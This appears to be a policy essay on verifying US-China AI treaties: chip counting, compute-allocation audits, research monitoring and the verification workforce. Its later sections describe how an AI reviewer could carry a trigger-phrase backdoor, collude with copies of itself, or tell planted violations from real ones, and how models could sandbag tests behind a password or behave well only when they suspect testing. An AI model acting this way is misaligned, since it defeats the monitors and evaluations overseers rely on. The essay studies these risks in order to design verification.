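With a good instrument and precise procedures, people without a technical background can do a lot of the work, and they can start soon. The agency went from a presidential order to its first inspections in under six months, whereas Fist expects a new chip design with verification features to take at least two years to account for most of the world's computing capacity. The six months slightly understate the preparation needed, because the first recruits already had years of experience with missiles, the Russian language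 or Soviet officials. An AI agency would have to find people who already knew data centers, the Chinese language or export records.

### Advice from arms control

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and co-author James McKeon draw on their experience in nuclear policy and complain that people in AI often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA looks inside a country to check that a civilian program is civilian. Arms-control inspectors check whether rival states are keeping an agreement, using a protocol those states negotiated. Counting chips resembles the IAEA's accounting, but a US-China treaty would be arms control, and its inspectors might have to work for the rival government, as they did at Votkinsk. Egan would like independent experts as well. When China blocked Australian lobsters on food-safety grounds in 2020, Australia's own tests did not settle the dispute, because each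 side had its own version.

Panda and McKeon also warn against planning for the worst case, which MIRI's draft comes close to requiring. Because the draft's main cap is so low, a cheater could break it with only 390 of the world's 20 million chips, or 0.002%, and no inspectorate could promise to find them. If the cap were 100 times higher, a cheater would need 39,000 H100s to reach it in 30 days. These would draw 27 megawatts, which satellite analysts and power companies would have a reasonable chance of noticing. But the higher cap would also allow much larger training runs, which MIRI's team considers dangerous.

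Panda and McKeon also worry about definitions, which they call both annoying and critical. Inspectors need to know before they arrive whether a broken chip counts, or one in a shipping crate, and whether the servers in two adjoining rooms are one cluster or two. Otherwise, each visit could end like the one on March 1, 1990. In its draft, MIRI answers the question about clusters with a limit on the speed of the link between the rooms. Panda and McKeon want the technical work to start now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts.

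According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the central difficulty is that the same access reassures one side and exposes the other. An inventory of chips and their outages shows an adversary how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets. Better analysis does not necessarily help, since AI that extracts more evidence of compliance from the data can also extract more secrets.

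No measurement can settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about risk, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

Claims about what is technically possible can be political too. In March 2026 the US semiconductor industry's association called the chip-tracking rules in a proposed law "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Daley proposes that both sides in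 such disputes test the methods together before they commit to positions. Scientists did this for the later, comprehensive test ban, but it took them two decades.

Daley also wants inspected states to be able to check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on, which was an issue in the dispute over magnetic tape at Votkinsk. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise look for ways to develop verification methods that both countries trust. They begin by turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, an inspector could check the claim "this building contains 4,000 chips, and these are their serial numbers", but "no dangerous AI" is too vague to check.

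### Neither alignment nor security

Daley writes that verification is "continuous with security engineering, but cannot be reduced to it", and counting chips is an example. Security engineers can design the seals and protect the keys used to answer pings, but they do not usually know how to trace a shipment through three resellers, negotiate access to a military site or decide whether a refused inspection breaches a treaty. Those tasks require intelligence analysts, diplomats and lawyers. The site visits also require inspectors, and technicians who know what a server room should look like.

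Alignment research contributes even less. Someone who has spent years testing whether models deceive their users is no better at counting racks than a company engineer, and both would do worse than a data-center technician. Either could learn to check serial numbers and seals in a few weeks, but treaty law and intelligence analysis are careers in themselves. Choosing between alignment expertise and security engineering therefore leaves out this third kind of expertise, which the other two depend on for a list of chips to check.

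Some people with that expertise have already moved into AI. Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russia nuclear arms control before he worked on chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students spent two days drawing lessons for AI from data on past treaties. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), which came out of that event, discusses how to measure the intensity of verification. But arms-control specialists are getting less practice in their own field. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (VCDNP, 2026) warns that future negotiators may be less capable if progress stays stalled.

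## Deciding what a rule forbids and what a model can do

At Votkinsk, inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one with two measurements. Some rules on AI would be almost as easy to apply, because the verifier would only have to count chips or operations. Others would require an expert opinion on what an experiment was for or what a model could do. How much a verifier needs alignment researchers depends mostly on which kind of rule the parties choose.

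| Rule | What the verifier has to decide | Who could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| No training at all | Whether anyone trained anything | Security and machine-learning engineers |
| A cap on FLOP per training run | How large the run was, and which operations belong to it | Machine-learning engineers |
| A limit on capabilities research that exempts safety research | What an experiment was for, and what else it could lead to | Machine-learning engineers and alignment researchers together |
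| A limit on what a model may be able to do | What the model could do if neither it nor its owner held anything back | Specialists in testing models, including alignment researchers |

A ban on all training takes the least judgment to apply because the purpose of the training doesn't matter. An inspector who discovers that a developer trained an adapter has found a violation, even if the developer only wanted to make the model more honest.

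Whoever writes a FLOP cap has to decide which operations count. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training (the initial training on huge amounts of text) took 90% to 99% of training computation when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of computation for other steps, such as generating text for a new model to learn from. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model and another 6 × 10²³ to generate its training data. The total exceeds a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but neither part does. An engineer can calculate both numbers, and a well-written rule would specify whether to add them.

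A cap also leaves researchers free to look for better methods. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a software overhang. If governments delay training runs while research continues, unused improvements accumulate, and capabilities could jump once a large run goes ahead. Rivals could also steal the improvements before then. A limit on research would prevent this, but someone would have to define what counts as capabilities research.

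### Accounting for every chip-hour

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and policy proposals about advanced AI. The article proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips would need such disclosures, including rules that never mention compute. If a company promised to wait before using a new model internally, for example, an auditor would have to confirm that none of the company's chips were secretly running it. The auditor would also have to check that the company wasn't getting the same help from a model it had released to customers or from a competitor's model.

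Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the reporting could work:

1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research jobs, it adds the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it adds the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later went into training.
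2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much compute sat idle. AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to come up.
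4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The disclosures could then support a slowdown in which companies move compute from capabilities research to other uses. Dean and Larsen give an illustration:

| Use of compute | Before the slowdown | During the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
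| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the remainder is customer traffic that the company later trains on. It counts as capabilities work, which brings the capabilities totals to 66% and 20%.

In a companion post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean the period when AI automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

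They argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown gives companies a strong motive to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. This figure is an estimate for a system that has only been proposed.

Would an error of 6% matter? Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, guesses that cutting research compute to a tenth would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If smaller cuts follow the same curve, then:

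slowdown ≈ (factor by which research compute falls)^0.78

Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 15% of the company's compute is a 4.4-fold reduction, which would make progress about 3.2 times slower. If secret capabilities research accounted for an error of six percentage points, the true share would be 21%, and progress would be about 2.4 times slower. The cheater would have undone roughly a quarter of the slowdown, which is bad but tolerable. But an error that large would be unacceptable for enforcing the main cap in MIRI's draft, where even 5% of unaccounted computation would be too much.

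Much of the audit resembles financial auditing. Dean and Larsen are especially worried that companies will do research on outside compute or misclassify capabilities work, since neither requires an outright lie. An accountant could look for payments to other cloud providers, but a security engineer would have to make sure that no job bypasses the log. The log also lacks transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to retain their text, so the auditor sees only the number of tokens. A company could pose as such a customer and have its own model do research. Misclassification is harder to audit, because even a complete and accurate log doesn't establish what a job was for.

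### Where safety research ends

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. Taken literally, this exempts very little, since safety work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. But their category for other research allows "minimal" effects on capabilities, and their exemption for internal inference allows any effect that isn't "significant". They admit there are many edge cases, and say the exact definition matters little so long as nobody can use exempt compute to make large gains in capability. Three common types of work show how hard that is to guarantee.

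A reward model scores another model's answers so that training can favor the better ones. An alignment team might build one to penalize flattery and false claims, and colleagues could use the same code to reward working software. An auditor could exempt the reward model as long as the company used it only for measurement, and the log would help the auditor check this because it records whether an inference job's output went into training. But then the team could not use it to make a real model more honest, which was the point of the research. To decide whether to allow that training, someone has to judge how much general ability it would add.

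Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, can have unexpected uses. Suppose a team looking for signs of deception notices that several of a model's layers do almost nothing. The company builds its next model without such layers, so it trains faster. Nobody could have known this when the team ran its job, and the company would have honestly reported the job as safety research. The auditor can reclassify the job later, but the company will still have what it learned.

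Training environments are automatically graded practice tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning. To study reward hacking, a researcher might write programming tasks with a flawed grader and see whether the model exploits the flaw. Once someone fixes the grader, the same tasks can train a model to program better. One research job in Dean and Larsen's mock-up of a log runs an evaluation script on a set of such environments. An auditor could not tell from the log entry alone whether the researcher was measuring a model or preparing to train one.

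Counting chip-hours does not help much with any of these, because important research can be cheap. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a MIRI paper, cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s devotes 4% of them to exempt research, and eight of those 4,000 chips are working on a forbidden idea. The chance that it appears among the 30 published project descriptions is:

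1 − (1 − 8/4,000)³⁰ ≈ 6%

The disclosures therefore help an auditor detect a large diversion of compute but do little to reveal a clever idea. This gap is somewhat less serious because, as Scher observes, many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at scale. The company would need larger experiments to find out which ideas are worth using, and an auditor is more likely to notice those.

A pause is easier to define when a company imposes it on itself. Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that the company can define the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects. For example, it could tell the pre-training team to stop and let the interpretability team continue. That definition would not carry over to a competitor with a different organization, and a company that wanted to cheat could transfer people to the interpretability team.

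The think tank IFP would instead specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and shift resources away from any that exceed a threshold. The researcher's intentions would then matter less, but somebody would still have to predict which activities are dangerous.

A verifier would want both engineers and alignment researchers to help with the classification. An engineer from an AI company would quickly see how useful the idle layers were. An alignment researcher would be more likely to notice that a supposed study of deception could not detect deception. Alignment researchers should not decide alone, though, because they have an interest in whether their own field gets an exemption.

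### Verifying inference first

A ban on all training would end all of these disputes. The AI Futures Project's main proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), begins with roughly such a ban. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China would declare their compute and pause all new training runs, probably by verifying that chips only do inference. Some training would resume later.

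*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes the two options. Inference-only verification confirms that the monitored chips run only permitted models, for example by re-running or proving a sample of the models' answers and accounting for undeclared work. Training verification, which is arguably harder technically, checks that training stays within agreed limits and so lets some training continue.

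Starting with inference has the advantage that the verifier needs only a list of permitted models and a way to check that the chips run nothing else. It does not have to judge whether a new training method is dangerous. Going without such tools may be much more expensive. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by a self-described non-expert who writes as David (in Somerville), concludes that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centers, and that verification tools would let them reopen.

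A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also favors starting with inference, and would rely on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. These audits would require some of the judgment that the simpler rule was supposed to avoid, because the auditor has to find out what a finished model can do.

Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification, but does not call it useless or want everyone to rush into training verification. The disagreement is therefore about how to divide effort between the two.

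There are good reasons for the warning. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so verifying that only inference is running may not slow it much. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* leaves open whether governments could set up inference verification quickly, because nobody has demonstrated a prototype that meets the required thresholds. Even if the pause works, Plan A predicts that a permanent one would collapse within years or decades, and a longer pause gives secret projects more time. If nobody has learned to verify training by then, governments will have to choose between extending a fragile pause and permitting training they can't check.

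The two options need different staff. In a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox call for people who understand hardware to build verification devices, auditing tools, and kits that restrict existing chips to inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists even simpler measures, including two that a data-center technician could carry out: unplugging cables between racks and periodically erasing clusters to delete hidden copies of a model in training.

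Verifying training also requires people who can read training code and, if safety training gets special treatment, people who can recognize it. An agency that hired only for the inference phase would have few such people when the pause ended. Plan A may have a related weakness. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan explains in detail how governments could see all use of compute but contains no procedures for making decisions.

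### Keeping watch on research

MIRI's draft agreement restricts research as well as training, and Scher's paper asks how anyone could check that. It leaves open which research governments should ban and describes 28 possible mechanisms, in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organizations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, advance review of research plans |
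| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what people ask models to do |
| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Protecting algorithms, data and the weights of capable models |

Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For example, world leaders could publicly declare that secret AI projects are a serious offense, even if a superior ordered them.

Many of the others need no knowledge of AI models. MIRI considers whistleblower protection the easiest to introduce because it requires no technical research. Scher's template is an American securities program that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Resident auditors have a precedent in the US nuclear regulator, which has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

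The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of researchers relevant to frontier AI. He guesses that a ban would reduce effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law. If 30,000 people do this research now, the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 would continue.

Automation could change this, because once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any people, and so has fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest challenge. On the other hand, people would raise fewer legal and moral objections to constant surveillance of an AI system than of a human researcher.

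One of the more promising mechanisms is for inspectors to review the code of training runs on declared chips and look for unfamiliar methods. Researchers could develop a forbidden method on a small hidden cluster, but they would need a large one to get the full benefit, and most large clusters would be monitored. Reviewing the code is a job for machine-learning engineers, who can tell a new algorithm from an old one with renamed variables.

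By a rough count, 11 of the 28 mechanisms require someone to judge what a piece of AI work does. One is reviewing research plans before work begins, though Scher warns that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult. Sorting jobs by power draw and similar signals would rarely be enough, because most realistic definitions of forbidden research don't match a pattern that a sensor can detect.

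### An AI as the inspector

AI companies write too much code for inspectors to read it all, and they would not want a rival's inspectors to read it. Scher therefore suggests that an AI system screen all production and research code at high-risk organizations. It would report only what matters for compliance, such as that a file contains a new training algorithm, and humans would review only the cases it flagged.

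Proving that the reviewer saw every file is a problem for security engineers, who could use a complete log and an attested copy of the model. But Scher also says the reviewer itself must be good at the task, resist attempts to trick it, and not try to sabotage the verification.

The last condition is an alignment problem, because a language model's behavior comes from training rather than from rules that an inspector can read. Whoever trained the reviewer could have taught it to approve any file that contains a certain phrase. The verifier could hash the reviewer's weights and prove that the right model ran without discovering the phrase. The reviewer could also have acquired unwanted goals by accident, which might make it lenient toward code that another copy of itself wrote or toward a project to build its successor.

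Scher and Thiergart similarly suggested in 2024 that an AI system both sides trusted could check complicated claims without revealing secrets, though this would depend on favorable developments in the technology. They also discussed having developers train all models to refuse to help violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for the models of the time, given a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for future models, much like the alignment problem in general.

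This is awkward for a treaty that aims to stop AI development until someone solves that problem. But the reviewer can be less capable than the systems the treaty is meant to prevent. The parties could choose an older model that researchers have studied for years, cut it off from the internet and limit it to a few fixed messages. Each side could also supply its own reviewer, so a violation would have to get past both.

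The verifier could also test the reviewer by planting, say, 300 violations in the code. If the reviewer catches them all, the verifier can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. This assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch a real violation as a planted one. A model that can distinguish the two could catch every planted violation and let real ones through.

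A security engineer can isolate the reviewer, and a machine-learning engineer can measure its accuracy. But alignment researchers routinely investigate whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking, which a typical company engineer has no experience doing.

### Testing a model that expects a test

Limits on a model's capabilities take the most judgment. Scher, for example, describes a rule to keep models from automating AI research. It would cap code at 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research skills.

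The first part takes more than simple counting. 5% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens is still 500 billion tokens of code, and someone would have to decide whether a textbook with worked programming examples counts as code.

Deciding what a model can do is the harder part. A test can show that a model can do something, but a low score doesn't show that it can't. Scher writes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

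Companies normally want their models to score high on tests, so they look for the best prompts and tools. Under the treaty's limit on abilities, a company would want a low score, and it could train its model to fail the test unless the prompt contained a password. Testers could respond by training the model further on the same kind of task to see whether a hidden ability quickly reappears. A company engineer could run that training, but deciding whether the testers had tried hard enough, or whether the model was still hiding an ability, requires experience with models that underperform on purpose.

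The model may also detect that it is being tested. Scher, citing Anthropic's 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview among other sources, notes that the field lacks evaluation methods that stay reliable as models become more aware of being tested. If a model detects signs of a test, its good behavior in that test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere, although detecting them does not necessarily make it behave better.

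Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of the cases where it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. A verifier trying to rule out that action would need about 300 cases where the model suspects nothing to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model suspects nine out of ten tests, the verifier would need to run about 3,000. This estimate is optimistic, because a model may suspect a test without showing it.

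More tests of the same kind are therefore a poor solution. Someone has to design situations that the model takes for real, or look inside it for signs that it suspects a test and check whether suppressing those signs changes its behavior. Alignment researchers work on these problems. They would be harder to replace in certifying that a model is safe, or that it lacks a dangerous ability, than in any other verification task.

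For now, test results could at least serve as a warning. If an agreement limits both compute and research, models should stop improving, so a new model that is much better than its predecessor would suggest that someone had broken one of the limits. Scher would treat such a result as a reason to investigate further, rather than as proof. This only works for models the verifier gets to test, so it would not reveal an entirely secret project.

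### Writing the judgment out of the rules

A treaty that depends on such tests may be a bad treaty. Negotiators could instead choose rules that inspectors can apply by counting chips and doing simple arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart took this approach by using limits on training compute. They thought that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe, but that the field understood AI safety too poorly to build a treaty on that.

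Larsen is open to a similar simplification, a limit on total compute. Moving compute from research to customers leaves a company with a large stock of chips that it could quickly move back to research if the rules collapsed. A limit on the total would avoid this, and Larsen expects it to be easier to enforce than Plan A's own rules.

Other proposals would rely more on human judgment so that the technology can be simpler. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies instead of waiting for futuristic devices. These auditors would need to understand the research they inspected, so the verifier would need fewer chip designers and more people who know models.

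Simple rules go out of date or forbid too much. As algorithms and data improve, a fixed FLOP cap allows more capable models every year. A ban on all training would last longer, but it would prevent companies from training models to be safer. Any exemption for that work would again require regulators to decide what counts as safety research.

MIRI's draft deals with this partly by moving the judgment from inspectors to a smaller group of experts, who would decide which techniques to approve and when to change the thresholds. Inspectors would compare training code with the list of approved techniques, which an engineer can do. This greatly reduces the number of alignment researchers the verifier needs, and it lets the two governments argue about a technique once instead of at every data center.

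The draft would also end the halt once developers can build superintelligence safely. Somebody would have to decide when that condition was met, and neither a chip count nor a security audit could settle it.

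## Who does verification work now, and which skills are short

Very few people work on verifying limits on AI. The most detailed count is in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, by Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced work on five neglected security problems with existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) in mind. That is equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time.

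Chaver listed the organizations in each area and estimated how many people at each one contribute to relevant projects. Chaver calls the investigation "relatively shallow" and expects to have missed independent and unpublished work.

Compute verification is one of the five problems. The table has six rows because Chaver counts stealing models separately from tampering with them.

| Problem | Estimated contributors |
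|---|---|
| Protecting models and algorithms from theft | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering, such as poisoned training data | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use models, and for what | 2–10 |
| Compute verification | 20–30 |
| Getting useful work from AI systems that nobody trusts | 5–15 |
| Detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission | 1–5 |

The midpoints add up to 119, which is consistent with Chaver's total. Chaver estimates that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, about seven times as many as work on compute verification.

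If verification has the same share of part-timers as the whole group, its 20 to 30 contributors do the work of about 7 to 15 full-time staff. By comparison, the American agency that inspected Soviet missiles planned to recruit up to 400 people. Inspecting is a different job from inventing equipment, but the equipment has to be invented first.

The figure for verification may be somewhat low because Chaver counts work on FlexHEG, a family of devices that would check or restrict AI chips, under controlling who can use models. Much of that work would also help verify a treaty.

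It is also hard to say how fast the field has grown. *AI hardware*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimated in mid-2023 that the equivalent of 10 to 20 full-time staff were working on compute governance because of existential risk, not counting those who forecast AI progress. But compute governance also includes questions such as who should have access to chips, so the two estimates measure different things.

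### Where the shortages are

Chaver reports three main shortages in AI infrastructure security:

- mid-career security engineers from leading AI companies, the largest cloud companies or national security
- people who have worked in depth with machine-learning systems, especially infrastructure and hardware
- people who can persuade governments or industry to adopt a solution, including writers of technical standards

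These shortages follow from how Chaver expects ideas to reach data centers. A policy research organization defines a problem and proposes a solution, a technical organization turns the proposal into something usable, and industry then adopts it because of sales, standards or regulation. Policy research is the most mature of these stages. For example, IAPS promoted checking chips' locations, an idea that later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and became an Nvidia feature.

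Chaver finds that the technical organizations outside the AI companies are underdeveloped and often missing. They would need security engineers who understand every layer of a machine-learning system and people who can attack a design as skillfully as a hostile state would. They would also need standards writers, because few technical standards are ready for legislators to use. Chaver would welcome entrepreneurs, formal verification experts and academic security researchers too, but warns that academics' work does not always fit easily into products that companies will adopt.

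This evidence doesn't show that verification can do without alignment researchers. Chaver deliberately left out work that relies on heavy machine-learning research, such as interpretability, alignment training and experiments on scheming (models that secretly pursue their own goals). The survey therefore could not reveal a shortage of those skills.

A skill can also be necessary without being in short supply. If the people already in the field know how to train models, a survey will show no shortage of that skill even if every project depends on it. Security engineers may be near the top of Chaver's list partly because people with a machine-learning background entered the field first.

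A companion post, *key problems in ai infrastructure*, is slightly better evidence because it lists useful backgrounds for each problem. For compute verification, it suggests experience with data-center and hardware security, AI workloads at a low level, and intelligence work and security against states. It suggests experience with backdoor research for protecting models from tampering, and machine-learning research for preventing misuse of stolen or openly available models, but it doesn't list machine-learning research for verification.

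However, one verification project the post proposes is a tool to confirm that a declared workload complies with an agreement, such as one that forbids automated AI research. A specialist in low-level workloads could establish what the chips computed. Deciding whether that was forbidden research would take someone who understands the research, as would classifying reward models and training environments for an audit.

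### A workshop alongside a security conference

In May 2026, two AI safety nonprofits, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, held a workshop on verification in San Francisco alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference on computer security. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended, according to the organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

The event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), says the workshop was for people with expertise in machine learning, cryptography, systems, hardware security and AI policy, along with independent evaluators and research funders. Of the 11 speakers it lists, seven came from universities and the others from Anthropic, RAND, Coefficient Giving and AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing.

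Many of the talks and discussions applied an established specialty to AI:

| Subject | Who discussed it |
|---|---|
| Faster zero-knowledge proofs | Bing-Jyue Chen, University of Illinois |
| Cheaper formal verification of software and hardware | Adam Chlipala, MIT |
| Detecting tampering from the physical properties of hardware | Shahin Tajik, Worcester Polytechnic Institute |
| Open hardware that outsiders can inspect | Quintus Kilbourn, Flashbots |
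| Running very large models in protected environments | Amean Asad, Confidential AI |
| Re-running a model's work despite rounding noise | Roy Rinberg, Harvard University |

Some questions on the program were closer to alignment research, such as how well behavioral tests can reveal that someone has changed a model, and how to detect hidden functions in training data or code. Participants also discussed extending the checks from inference to training, which would require more people who know how companies train models.

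Companies also have a commercial reason to take part. Proof of which model is running would let an AI company detect tampering by an insider and let a customer confirm that evaluators had tested the same model. According to the summary, this application received considerable attention. An engineer can therefore work on a tool that a treaty would need, even if their employer has never considered one.

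FAR AI does alignment research itself and could easily have filled a room with alignment researchers, but it held its workshop next to a security conference, where it would meet cryptographers and hardware specialists. That choice suggests the organizers thought those people were missing. We can learn little about what verification needs from the mix of speakers, because a workshop at that venue will naturally attract security researchers.

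The attendance figure is consistent with Chaver's much lower estimate for verification, because a cryptographer can spend a day at a workshop without joining the field. To turn some of this interest into work, the organizers offered quick research grants and advertised a Coefficient Giving program for people who wanted to found or join an organization. They also pointed out that RAND and two companies, Amodo Design and Lucid Computing, were hiring people to build prototypes.

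### The companies that build prototypes

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the people developing this technology as "a small group of engineers". Several of them work at Amodo, which hosts the chips and measuring equipment used in the experiments on power draw. Amodo is a general hardware engineering company in Sheffield and London, and its other projects include new kinds of motors and a drone-mounted laser system. Its co-founder Tom Milton has a degree in bioengineering and previously worked for companies in biotechnology, surgery and pumps (The Org, *Tom Milton*).

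Amodo Design's job advertisement, *AI Verification*, says the company builds both components and prototypes of full verification systems, and talks to governments and AI developers about them. The company wants to make sure that somebody builds the final systems, but does not insist on doing so itself.

According to another advertisement, Amodo Design's *Firmware Engineer*, most of the company's teams have about four engineers, most projects last two to eight months, and each engineer usually has one main project and helps with one or two smaller ones. An engineer could spend the spring on a network tap and the autumn on a motor. This makes it easy to bring in people who have never worked on AI. It also explains why a count of contributors can be two or three times the number of full-time equivalents.

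Amodo also publishes a status report on the technology needed to classify workloads by re-running samples. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the algorithms have made significant progress, but almost everything needed to turn them into a working system has not. Among the kinds of work that the report grades as not on track are:

- securing the servers that do the re-running
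- reporting the results of verification
- making sure that people have installed the network taps properly
- physical security and audits

Nobody has started trying to break the re-running method, either. Lucid Computing has an interest in emphasizing these gaps, because it proposes to fill some of them with a place to test verification systems against attack, but the grades come from Amodo.

This list is more direct evidence about skills than any survey of opinions. The algorithms have advanced the most, and a machine-learning engineer or an alignment researcher who trains models can work on them at a desk with a few rented chips. Most of the lagging work requires security engineers, or people who can inspect cables in someone else's building. The lag may reflect a shortage of these people, but it could also reflect a lack of money or the order of the work, since it makes sense to finish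 an algorithm before securing the server that will run it.

People without a laboratory can do some of the remaining work. *Fides*, an anonymous open-source version of a network tap, counts 17 strands of work in Amodo's report and grades 11 of them as at least partly possible in software. The count is rough, since the grades add up to 18. If it is about right, around a third of the work requires hardware from the start.

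The design of a system also affects which specialists it needs. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the only parts that both sides must trust are analog components that they can inspect. The rest of the security comes from repeating computations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also avoids relying on a processor that both sides trust. A verifier who chose such a design would need fewer people who can take apart a modern chip and more electronics engineers and technicians.

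### What employers and organizers ask for

In its advertisement for verification work, Amodo says it expects to expand seven kinds of role: leadership, governance research, technical writing, software engineering, machine-learning engineering, firmware engineering and electrical engineering. The table compares these with the other lists of wanted skills.

| Skill | Chaver's main shortages | Companion post, for verification | Amodo's verification roles | AViD's intended audience |
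|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Machine-learning engineering or infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware or firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cryptography | No | No | No | Yes |
| Policy, governance or standards | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment research | Not surveyed | No | No | Not named |

Every list includes machine-learning engineering and hardware but not alignment research. An alignment researcher who trains models could still apply for Amodo's machine-learning jobs.

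Amodo's advertisement does not name security engineering, which is surprising because much of the unfinished work in its own status report concerns security. However, the roles it lists are only examples, and applicants do not have to choose one. A firmware engineer may also do much security work without having it in the job title.

According to the firmware advertisement, applicants should have a strong background in embedded software (software for the small computers inside devices) and have written production firmware for microprocessors. Experience with FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture) is desirable. Applicants are not asked for any knowledge of AI. The job covers the whole company, so the advertisement is only indirect evidence about verification, but it gives an idea of what building a network tap involves.

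In another version of this advertisement, Amodo Design invites applications from new graduates as well as the most senior engineers. Chaver's emphasis on mid-career people may therefore apply more to those who lead projects or plan defenses against a state than to the rest of a team.

Job advertisements mainly reflect what the employer does. Amodo builds hardware, so it looks for hardware engineers. A group that audited research projects would look for people who can read training code, but no such group exists yet, so job advertisements are bound to understate the need for such staff.

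### Where the authors work

The affiliations of people who publish on verification give a different impression. The table counts authors from three organizations with a background in alignment (MATS, FAR AI and MIRI) across four pieces of experimental work on re-running computations and classifying workloads.

| Work | Authors | At MATS, FAR AI or MIRI | Other affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR*, on re-running inference | 6 | 5 | One author elsewhere |
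| Kimpson, Baker and Graham, on power meters | 3 | 2 | Oxford's engineering department |
| Rahman and Tajdari, on chip readings | 2 | 1 | University of Virginia |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, on power draw | 2 | 0 | Pivotal Research, Intelligence Security Laboratories |

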